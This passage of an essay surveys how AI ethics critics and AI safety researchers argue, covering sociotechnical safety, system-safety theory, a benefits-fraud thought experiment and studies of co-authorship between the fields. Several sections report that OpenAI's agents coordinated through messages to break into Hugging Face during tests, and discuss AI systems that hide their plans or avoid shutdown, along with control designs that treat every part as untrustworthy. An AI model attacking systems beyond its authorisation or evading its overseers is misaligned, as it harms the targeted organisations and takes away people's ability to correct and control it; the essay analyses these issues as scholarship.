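His evidence was mostly his own experience, on projects where mistakes probably did little harm. He compared his agents' coordination to the Bolshoi Ballet's. But the same newsletter's news summary, which an AI agent wrote, mentions a Stanford study in which teams of AI agents consistently did worse than their best member. He thought artificial general intelligence, as usually understood, was still a little way off, but that the label didn't matter because an automated remote worker would affect the economy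 the same way whatever people called it.

### Criticism that does not depend on failure

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, wants other critics to change their arguments. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026), he accepts that agents handle complex tasks efficiently and can rewrite code until it works. He says critics can discuss what models cannot or should not do "without denying what they can do".

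He still compares models to stochastic parrots. He describes an agentic system as a "stochastic flock" that combines the outputs of many parrots and is harder to inspect than a single model. He argues that no one can explain the reasons behind the code such a system generates, because no one thought it through, and that people should distrust the code until they have verified it. In one of his examples, a man generates a household budget program that suits him, but a fixed number hidden in the code causes a single mother who uses it to overdraw her account.

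"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) used the parrot partly to explain why models would fail at tasks that require meaning. Salvaggio uses it mainly to argue that people must check the output and take responsibility for it. His argument is easier to defend now that agents often succeed, but it makes the comparison less distinctive, because a company should also test important code written by people, and human programmers can't always explain old code either.

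Salvaggio mainly argues that critics weaken their case when they add that AI doesn't work. He writes that systems that don't work "would pose no threat to labor", and that if the industry were failing, critics would only have to wait. This goes too far, since the eating disorders helpline lost its staff before its chatbot failed. But he is right that an objection to surveillance or concentrated power should not depend on the next model being bad.

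The essay is evidence of how he wants critics to argue. It records his view at only one date, so without an earlier statement that conflicts with it, it is not evidence that he changed his own position.

### Other critics

For most of the other well-known critics, the public record shows no change or is too thin to tell.

| Person | Earlier statement | Later statement | Documented change |
|---|---|---|---|
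| Arvind Narayanan | May 2023: preventing extinction is not a global priority | April 2025: AI is a normal technology | None on existential risk |
| Sayash Kapoor | 2024: a book skeptical of existential risk | April 2025: AI is a normal technology | None on existential risk |
| Margaret Mitchell | March 2023: ignoring active harms is a privilege | Early 2025: nobody should build fully autonomous agents | None, because the questions differ |
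| Inioluwa Deborah Raji | 2022: fears of losing control are "extremely premature" | None found on this question | Unknown |
| Abeba Birhane, who studies AI training data | None found | None found | Unknown |
| Meredith Whittaker | May 2023: warnings about superhuman AI distract from urgent threats | March 2026: endorses a declaration that would prohibit superintelligence for now | Allies, but not capability |

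The book is *AI Snake Oil*, which Kapoor wrote with Narayanan. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* called it the article writer's favorite case for skepticism about existential risk. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay still rejected "utopian and dystopian visions" that treat AI as a separate species (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

By 2025, Mitchell had begun writing about the danger that AI agents might override human control, which resembles a concern of safety researchers. But she had not withdrawn her 2023 objection to talk of digital minds, and she still avoided crediting AI systems with agency.

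Whittaker's statements are further apart. In 2023 she told Fast Company that she was disappointed by the "autumn-years redemption tour" of Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to warn about the technology. She complained that he had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they took risks to challenge the industry. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes an interview in which she described AI as basically statistical systems that companies claim are intelligent.

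In March 2026 she endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with staff from the Future of Life Institute and members of Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of frontier models. One of the declaration's 33 principles would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Others deal with privacy, monopolies and company liability, issues she had worked on for years.

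Her endorsement shows that she was willing to join people whose warnings she had criticized, but not that she now thinks superintelligence is close or that AI might kill everyone. Endorsers didn't have to be satisfied with every detail, since one organization signed while noting that some of the liability provisions needed more work.

Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger, who co-wrote Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper on agents, also endorsed the declaration. In that paper, they had already discussed systems that might seek power or resist shutdown, so their endorsement doesn't show that they changed position.

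### What a signature shows

The same prohibition appeared earlier in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg Law reported on October 22, 2025, in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. More than 71,000 people have signed it. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), carries a later date than the launch. It lists Paolo Benanti, an ethics scholar who advises the pope on AI, among the notable signatories. Searches found no earlier statement of his on superintelligence to compare with this one.

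The announcement does not name Gebru, Bender, Mitchell, Raji, Birhane or Whittaker. It names only a few dozen people, so any of these six could have signed without being mentioned. Not signing would also be hard to interpret, because someone might support the prohibition but distrust the organizers.

Signatures on different statements may not be comparable, because the statements asked for different things. The March 2023 letter called for an immediate pause in training the largest models, the May 2023 statement named a priority without proposing a policy, and the October 2025 statement called for a ban only on superintelligence. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that he refused to sign the pause letter, which he thought was badly flawed, but signed the other two. Someone who saw only the lists of signatories might wrongly conclude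 that he had become more worried between March and May 2023.

People also sign for different reasons. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories of the pause letter about their motives, which can't be inferred from the list of names.

### Does granting capability help the companies?

Some critics reply that anyone who says AI is capable lends credibility to company marketing, and their worry is reasonable. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes how leading companies present superintelligence as inevitable, and quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying the company is "now confident" it knows how to build artificial general intelligence. A known critic who praises current products may make such forecasts more believable than an advertisement could.

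Lazar answered in 2025 that conditional claims "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype". That is too strong, because readers often forget the condition. He also went beyond conditional claims in his 2026 newsletter, where he told philosophers to start using commercial products.

If critics deny capabilities that people see every day, those people may also stop listening to them about surveillance or labor. Admitting that a system is capable can also strengthen the case for regulating it. Agents need strict containment only if they can break into systems, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's agents could.

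Searches found no study of whether scholars' concessions affect sales or investment, so the size of the marketing effect is unknown. The effect probably depends on what they concede. Saying that an agent can write a working program doesn't imply that superintelligence is inevitable, especially if the speaker also says which tasks the agent failed at and who checked the results. An AI company could use Lazar's advice to philosophers in an advertisement almost unchanged, but Salvaggio's warning that people should distrust an agent's code until they have verified it would be of little use to the company.

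## What is sociotechnical safety, and who accepts it?

The workshop Lazar helped organize in November 2023 had "sociotechnical AI safety" in its title. Sociotechnical safety is the view that people must study and secure AI safety across a system's whole social setting, not just in the model. Ethics scholars and safety researchers both use the phrase, but not always with the same aims.

### From a coal mine to safety engineering

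*A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024), a Data & Society explainer, traces the word "sociotechnical" to a British coal mine after the Second World War. The miners had worked in small, stable teams paid by the weight of coal they dug. The owner bought large machines that should have raised output, but the machines broke up the teams, and the miners became unhappy and slowed down. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute concluded that the owner had to treat the machinery and the miners' social life as one system.

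Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, brought in a second tradition, system safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe 2022) applies the work of Nancy Leveson, who has studied accidents in systems that software helps to control, such as aircraft. Her first lesson is that a system can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable, and safe even when they are not. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe 2025) gives an example of each. An accurate face recognition system can help someone with bad intentions to marginalize a group. A wrong weather forecast seldom endangers a plane, because pilots receive new measurements and train for surprises.

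In Leveson's theory, a person or program that controls a process needs four things: a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and an accurate model of how it works. Accidents often happen when that model is wrong. Investigators should therefore ask what the controller could see and do before they blame operator error.

Leveson's last lesson is that blame is the enemy of safety, because people who fear punishment hide what went wrong. This is in tension with the work on traceability, which tries to find out who must answer for harm. Dobbe borrows a solution from Sidney Dekker, a pilot and safety researcher who wants organizations to separate accident inquiries from performance reviews and to let employees appeal. That protects a nurse or test driver who reports a mistake, while the employer can still owe compensation to the people it harmed.

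Dobbe had already tested the safety field's vocabulary with Deborah Raji, who co-wrote "The Fallacy of AI Functionality". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper that Dobbe's chapter dates to 2020, compares three problems from a well-known 2016 list by Dario Amodei and others with real cases. In March 2018, for example, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at her phone. Uber's managers could review what drivers had been doing, but they rarely did. A safety researcher might call the crash a case of "absent supervision" and look for a better way to supervise the car, even though Uber already had one.

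Raji and Dobbe write that American crash investigators named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. Dobbe's chapter says, more exactly, that the investigators named the driver's role as the probable cause and the company's procedures and culture as contributing causes. A sociotechnical account therefore adds causes without clearing the driver. Raji and Dobbe also chose their few cases to fit the definitions, so the cases can show that the 2016 vocabulary leaves something out, but not how often the omission matters.

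### A model that passes its tests

Dobbe's main example from government is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, with help from a system that classified people by risk. Many families went into debt and lost homes or cars. Dobbe argues that the authorities should have considered what a false accusation does to a household, which would have led them to provide due process. But the algorithms also discriminated by ethnicity and income, so a good test of the model would have revealed part of the problem.

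Suppose another benefits office has a better model. The office receives 50,000 claims a month, 500 of them fraudulent. The model flags 450 of the fraudulent claims, along with 990 honest ones. It classifies about 98% of all claims correctly and is equally accurate for every ethnic group, so it passes its tests.

The rules require an employee to check each of the 1,440 flagged claims, but the office has enough staff to check only 480. Managers earn bonuses for money saved, so they stop payment on the other 960 without checking them. If the staff pick claims at random and always recognize an honest one, 660 honest people lose their income each month. The letter they receive doesn't give a reason or a way to appeal.

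| Finding | Model-only recommendation | Sociotechnical recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags 990 honest claims | Retrain it to raise fewer false alarms | Keep paying until a person has checked the claim |
| Staff can check a third of the flags | None, since staffing is outside the model | Hire more staff, or flag only as many claims as they can check |
| Bonuses reward stopped payments | None | Deduct wrongly stopped payments from the savings |
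| Claimants can't appeal | Perhaps generate an explanation for each flag | Give reasons, and allow an appeal to someone outside the office |

If retraining halved the false alarms, about 240 honest people would lose their income instead of 660. A rule against stopping payment before a check would reduce that number to zero without changing the model. But the office would fall 960 checks further behind every month and keep paying fraudulent claims until it checked them, so it would also need more staff or a better model.

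The same kind of analysis can also explain why a system succeeds. Chen and Metcalf describe Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University's hospital that warns staff of possible sepsis. Its designers had planned around doctors' expertise, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of using it and interpreting its output. They also repaired the disruption it caused to routines and relationships on the wards. An evaluation of the software alone would have missed this work, and a hospital that bought the program without training its nurses might have got much worse results.

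### From engineering to politics

Dobbe had written mainly about systems already in use. In their Science article *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) extended the argument to advanced AI and asked who decides what safety research is for. They pointed out that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They concluded that only a sociotechnical approach "can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI." The word "only" is hard to defend, since a purely technical fix, such as closing a security hole, can remove a danger by itself. Their argument better supports the weaker claim that technical work is insufficient.

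Chen and Metcalf turned the idea into questions for legislators: what systems surround the technology, what problem it can solve, and which inequalities of power are involved. They applied the second question to a 2016 American law that required Medicaid home health aides to log their activities and location in an app. Legislators wanted to reduce fraud and waste, but much of an aide's work does not divide into tasks that an app can count, and many aides felt watched or even treated as criminals. A better app would have been less annoying, but it would still have left open whether the government should track these workers at all.

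Their third question shows how a safety measure can move harm instead of removing it. A test of OpenAI's chatbot would show that it produced less abusive text, but not what the Kenyan data workers had to read to make that possible.

In 2024, safety researchers drew up their own program, *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues), with 15 proposals. Most grew out of conversations at a workshop on human-compatible AI in Berkeley. The 14 contributors included David Krueger and Victoria Krakovna, who are known for work on the risks of advanced AI. Some proposals concern institutions, such as clearer liability and support for whistleblowers. Others would change how researchers judge technical work, including interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. For example, Curtis and colleagues want to measure whether an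 explanation helps people predict the model's behavior or make better decisions with it, since a confusing or overconfident explanation can make decisions worse.

### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also worked on agentic profiles, proposed a link between the two fields' concerns in "Two Types of AI Existential Risk". Safety researchers usually describe decisive risks, in which one overt event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, kills everyone or ends civilization's prospects. Accumulative risks build up through smaller harms that worsen one another and weaken a society's institutions, until a shock that the society could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

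In a hypothetical country, AI-generated fakes have made people distrust official warnings, wrongful fraud accusations have turned many of them against the state, and companies have stopped training the engineers who could run the power grid by hand. A cyberattack then shuts down the grid. Ten years earlier, people would have followed instructions and engineers would have restored the supply within days. On Kasirzadeh's view, someone who had worked on fair benefit decisions or entry-level jobs would have been reducing existential risk, whether or not they thought of it that way.

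The accumulative account answers the 2023 argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, because some present harms would be the early stages of a catastrophe. Hazra and colleagues make a similar argument about people losing influence as they lose work. The account's weakness is that almost any harm could count as a contribution to catastrophe, and nobody knows how much damage a society can absorb. To set priorities, researchers would have to show how particular harms reinforce one another. Decisive risk would also remain, since fixing harms such as unfair benefits decisions would not stop a superintelligence.

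In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a literature review to argue that AI safety had never been only about extinction. They warn that presenting it as if it were may make researchers with other motives feel excluded, give the public a false picture of the field, and lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general. They searched two large databases, added influential papers by following citations, and selected 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noise and unusual cases in data, which can make a model fail, and the smallest with undesirable behavior, including systems that rewrite their own code or escape human control.

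The search terms partly explain this result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for papers containing forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard word in research on noisy data. They acknowledge that they left out online forums where people concerned about extinction publish much of their work. The review shows that much research fits a broad definition of AI safety, but not that people who call themselves AI safety researchers have such broad interests. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh still consider existential risk important, and they list the meaning of "sociotechnical AI safety" as an open question.

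### Where the idea took hold

The word "sociotechnical" spread quickly through official documents. Chen and Metcalf found it in the risk framework that the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023, and in the British government's introduction to its AI Safety Institute a year later. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI used it too. At Google DeepMind, Weidinger and colleagues drew on the idea when they proposed three layers of evaluation.

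Binding rules changed less. While negotiating the European Union's AI Act, legislators rejected a proposal that standards take account of "democratic and sociotechnical aspects". Dobbe's 2025 brief criticizes the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had just published, for defining safety as avoiding harmful outputs. The report did recommend system safety methods, but its summary for policymakers omitted them.

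Governments were also moving away from the word "safety". In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Security" suggests protection against enemies and criminals, which leaves out a benefits office that harms people because it is understaffed. But the British institute's work remained broader than its new name suggests, and it went on to support the persuasion experiments and the review of benchmarks.

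By 2026, the clearest meeting place for technical and sociotechnical safety researchers was the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). According to Bo and colleagues, it attracts many technical safety researchers, unlike FAccT and AIES. They surveyed 93 experts, recruited mainly from its attendees. Of these, 32 worked on technical questions, 26 on sociotechnical ones, 25 on governance and 10 on ethical norms.

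Respondents broadly agreed that research with human participants produces valuable evidence about AI's harms. But the technical researchers tended to value it less and worked across disciplines less often. People who attend such a conference are probably more open to other fields than their colleagues, so the gap may be wider elsewhere. Bo and colleagues also found that researchers lacked the time, money and access to participants that such work requires.

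### Does it change who decides?

Many ethics scholars worry that companies will adopt the vocabulary of sociotechnical safety without giving up power. Chen and Metcalf report that some technologists already use "sociotechnical" to dismiss social problems they consider outside an engineer's job, which reverses the word's meaning. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn of "superficial co-optation", in which one camp cites the other's concerns as cover without changing its own methods or priorities. Bo and colleagues call a related practice "human-washing".

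One reply is that Chen and Metcalf's third question, who has power over a system, tests whether a company takes the approach seriously. A company that studies its users but gives them no say fails that test. Chen and Metcalf also recommend stronger unions and enforcement of labor law alongside technical measures. Curtis and colleagues expect that regulators will have to require companies to consult affected groups before releasing powerful systems, because few will do so voluntarily.

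The reply is only partly convincing. Curtis and colleagues excluded proposals to create public institutions or change corporate structures because these did not involve new research. That limit is reasonable for a research agenda, but it omits some of the changes that would most affect who makes decisions. Dobbe admits that safety engineering can itself entrench existing power, and wants vulnerable people to help design the controls. In the benefits office, claimants would help write the rule on when payments stop.

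Other critics reject "safety" as the main goal, however broadly people define it. Law and McCall (2024), both sociologists, argue that the safety approach is dominant but inadequate, and contrast it with an approach based on equity. A hiring tool might harm nobody who uses it and still mostly benefit people who were already well off.

Critics on the opposite side complain that a broad definition confuses unrelated problems. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who called the "purposeful confusion of terms" absurd and contrasted human extinction with the diversity of people in generated images. These problems differ in scale, but *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that researchers should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. This standard lets them give extinction far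 more weight than a poor image, as long as they don't ignore a harm because of the field it belongs to.

### Systems that resist correction

A safety researcher can object that staffing, incentives and appeals offer little protection against an AI system that resists correction. Under Leveson's own theory, a controller must be able to observe a system and act on it. The benefits office's reviewers could not observe the plans of a system that hid them or act on a system that avoided being shut down, even if the office hired many more reviewers.

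One proposal from Curtis and colleagues addresses this by building AI systems from separate parts and treating every part as untrustworthy. One part helps people write down what a solution must do, another proposes solutions, and a third produces a proof that a solution meets the requirements. People can review each step, and different groups can argue about the requirements before the system acts. Several organizations were building simple prototypes for fields such as cybersecurity and supply chains. But a proof covers only the requirements that people wrote down, and it depends on an accurate model of the world.

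Dobbe's answer is more restrictive. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron because nobody can specify in advance what such a system should do in every setting. He recommends simpler models wherever mistakes are dangerous. But a hospital that follows this advice could still be attacked by a general-purpose agent that a laboratory has built.

The break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to both the objection and the replies. A reporting system like those in aviation might have alerted OpenAI's managers to the messages between agents in time to stop the tests, without any advance in alignment research. But such a system would not have made the agents less willing to attack, and more capable agents might have left no messages to report.

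## Do publication records show the two communities converging?

Ethics and safety researchers can use the same phrase, "sociotechnical safety", and even attend the same conference without working together. Publication records can show who writes papers with whom and how often papers in one field discuss the other, but they are less useful for showing whether the two fields agree.

### Who writes with whom?

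Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. The conferences included FAccT and AIES, and most of the others cover machine learning or language processing in general. They searched the papers for 114 keywords typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "disparate impact". They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

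They then built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. Of these links, 83.1% joined people in the same field. If people chose co-authors at random from two fields of similar size, about half of the links would.

Some of that difference comes from the method. Authors are labeled by their papers, so a joint paper pushes both of its authors toward the same label. Suppose two people write three papers each, one of them together, and we sort each person by the subject of most of their papers. Even if a coin toss decided the subject of every paper, they would end up in the same group 62.5% of the time. The effect is larger for teams that write nearly everything together. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels among authors, but shuffling also breaks the link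 between joint papers and labels, so the comparison doesn't correct for this effect. Researchers probably favor co-authors from their own field, but the 83.1% figure overstates how much.

The keywords are also crude. In the list, "explainability" is a safety term and "transparency" is an ethics term, so a paper about explaining loan refusals could appear to belong to both fields. In a test on 225 papers sorted by hand, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also wrongly flagged many papers. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined how safety-related or ethics-related each remaining paper was. By this measure, 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record, either because many people work in both fields or because the keywords can't separate the fields cleanly.

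Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ana is two steps from Chloe. The top 5% of authors, about 230 people, accounted for 88.1% of these connections. (The abstract gives a similar figure for 5% of papers, but the detailed results are for authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people who could easily leave. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels. In most co-author networks, a few people who write with many others connect the rest, so this result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

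Their count of steps is more informative. A chain of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The fields are therefore somewhat further apart than they would be by chance. However, such a chain connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher, so ethics research looks more like scattered small groups than one closed group.

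The study pools all its years, so it can't show whether joint work became more common. It also leaves out preprints, where safety researchers often publish new work.

### How papers treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked how much papers in AI ethics and AI safety discuss the other field. They examined 3,555 papers, including 1,775 from FAccT and AIES going back to 2018. The other 1,780 are safety papers from their earlier literature review and from a list of laboratories and individual researchers. They say they collected the papers on July 9, 2025, although some of their examples come from the AIES proceedings of that October.

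They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the four combinations of high and low scores give four modes. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

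| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Papers classed as compartmentalized coexistence connect the concerns of both fields but don't examine their disagreements. Critical bridging papers also examine the disagreements. Radical confrontation papers reject the other field's approach. One example is "The Fallacy of AI Functionality", which argued that fears of losing control assume that the systems work.

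Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't measure intent. A paper that proves a theorem about fair lending would count as disengaged even though it has no particular reason to mention runaway AI. Most papers in any field probably ignore neighboring fields, so to judge whether 95.4% is unusually high, we would need the same figure for another pair, such as economics and sociology.

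Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. This fits the distraction argument of 2023, but confrontation was rare. About a quarter of ethics papers referred to safety research, and only 5.5% of those confronted it. About 40% of safety papers referred to ethics research, though usually in passing.

The small categories are also the least certain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by scoring 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was a modest 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations where the scores differed, and changed their own scores if they found the explanations convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the two sets of scores were no longer independent.

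The papers checked included a random sample of only 100 disengaged ones. If the model had misclassified 1% of all disengaged papers, that would be about 34 papers, more than the entire radical confrontation category. A sample of 100 could easily include none of them. Such an error wouldn't change the finding that most papers don't discuss the other field, but it might change the comparison among the three rare modes.

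### Shared subjects and different questions

Ethics and safety researchers study many of the same things, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use, but they often ask different questions about them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that in papers on models anyone can download, ethics researchers tend to ask who is liable for harm, while safety researchers ask how people might misuse the models. On explanations, ethics researchers have mostly asked whether an automated decision comes with an explanation a person can act on, whereas safety researchers have more often tried to understand and control the model's internal workings.

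The two fields overlap most directly on the question of whose values a system should follow. About 30% of the critical bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers. A critical bridging paper might use a safety technique that trains a model on human preferences to study whose preferences should count. But none of the 59 bridging papers addressed making systems robust against attack, while about a fifth of disengaged papers did.

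The two communities also wrote about agents differently. Ethics papers looked more at harm to people who interact with an agent, while safety papers looked more at agents that act alone or with one another. Only six papers in the three rare modes considered whether AI systems that are safe separately might be dangerous together. A year later, OpenAI's agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face, which made that question urgent.

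Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide the only evidence here of a trend. They used a program that turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. They then compared the lists for safety and ethics papers year by year. The two fields became more alike, mainly because safety papers became more like the average ethics paper.

This may be a sign of convergence, but it may also have more ordinary causes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that researchers may be using the same AI tools to polish their prose. The two fields also came to study the same technology. In 2019, a safety paper might have described a simulated robot and an ethics paper a credit score, but in 2025 both were likely to begin with large language models. That would make the lists of numbers more similar even if the researchers disagreed about everything else.

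Shared subjects are poor evidence of shared beliefs, as the study's own results show. Critics have to write about a subject to attack someone else's view of it. The researchers sorted the risks and remedies in each paper into categories drawn from each field. Categories from ethics research made up 61% of those in safety papers that bridged the fields, 57% in safety papers that confronted ethics research, and 28% in disengaged safety papers. The same share of bridging and confrontational papers, 44%, discussed how to think about catastrophe.

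The two fields sometimes reach the same conclusion separately. In the rare modes, about three-quarters of the papers from each field questioned what evidence is good enough to support a claim about safety. One ethics paper argues that many benchmarks don't define what they measure. A safety paper argues that a tool meant to detect whether a model "believes" a sentence may only detect whether the sentence contains a word like "not". Both points are about construct validity, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the biggest opportunity for cooperation is a joint account of what evaluations can establish.

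### What researchers say when asked

In a study that appeared in August 2026, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers on their beliefs about four risks: programmers losing their skills, minority languages disappearing, biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring, and human extinction. They also interviewed 17 researchers at length.

Respondents rated biased decisions and extinction as more serious than the other two risks. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between disciplines in these ratings. This is the best evidence in the three studies that the groups share some beliefs, but it is limited. The groups were small, so the survey could have missed a real difference. The survey also defined risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, so one person might rate extinction highly because it seems likely, and another because it would be so severe, even if they think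 it very unlikely.

The groups differed more over methods. For each risk, respondents rated methods that involve studying people, such as testing programmers over several years, and methods that don't, such as an automated benchmark. For a serious existing risk, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods involving people about 0.74 points higher than those without on a five-point scale, and technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points higher. For a serious future risk, such as extinction, the differences were about 0.41 and 0.09 points. Technical researchers therefore favored research on people for existing risks but understandably saw little advantage in it for the future risks that safety research is best known for, since nobody can observe how people respond to a superintelligence.

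Some of the reluctance was about cost. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had been unable to run a $300,000 study with human participants. Other doubts were about quality. A technical researcher thought interview evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers, and a governance researcher called existing trials of how people work with AI badly designed. Some technical researchers were equally critical of their own field. One complained of an "obsession with a single metric" and said such scores had no construct validity.

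The survey probably overstates agreement between the fields, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through IASEAI and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. Even so, one interviewee said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that its attempts to bridge the fields hadn't quite worked that year. The survey's categories also don't match the two fields exactly, because someone who designs fairness algorithms might count as a technical researcher. The survey was run only once, so it can't show whether opinions were moving closer.

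### Too early for the break-ins

None of these studies counts ethics papers on AI agents by year, which would measure more directly how far the field took up the subject. Such a count could not rely on titles alone, because "agent" can also mean a person, a chatbot or a robot. It should also report agent papers as a share of the total, since the conferences are growing. FAccT (2026) received 985 full submissions, up from 812, so the number of papers on agents could rise even if interest in them stayed the same. Papers on older subjects also continue to appear. FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2025 includes work on emotion recognition in job interviews and on audits under New York City's hiring law.

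The newest proceedings are also too early to show how ethics scholars responded to the events of July 2026. FAccT's deadline for 2026 papers was January 13. The deadline for AIES's October meeting, the *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), was May 21, about two months before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. FAccT papers responding to the break-in can appear in 2027 at the earliest.
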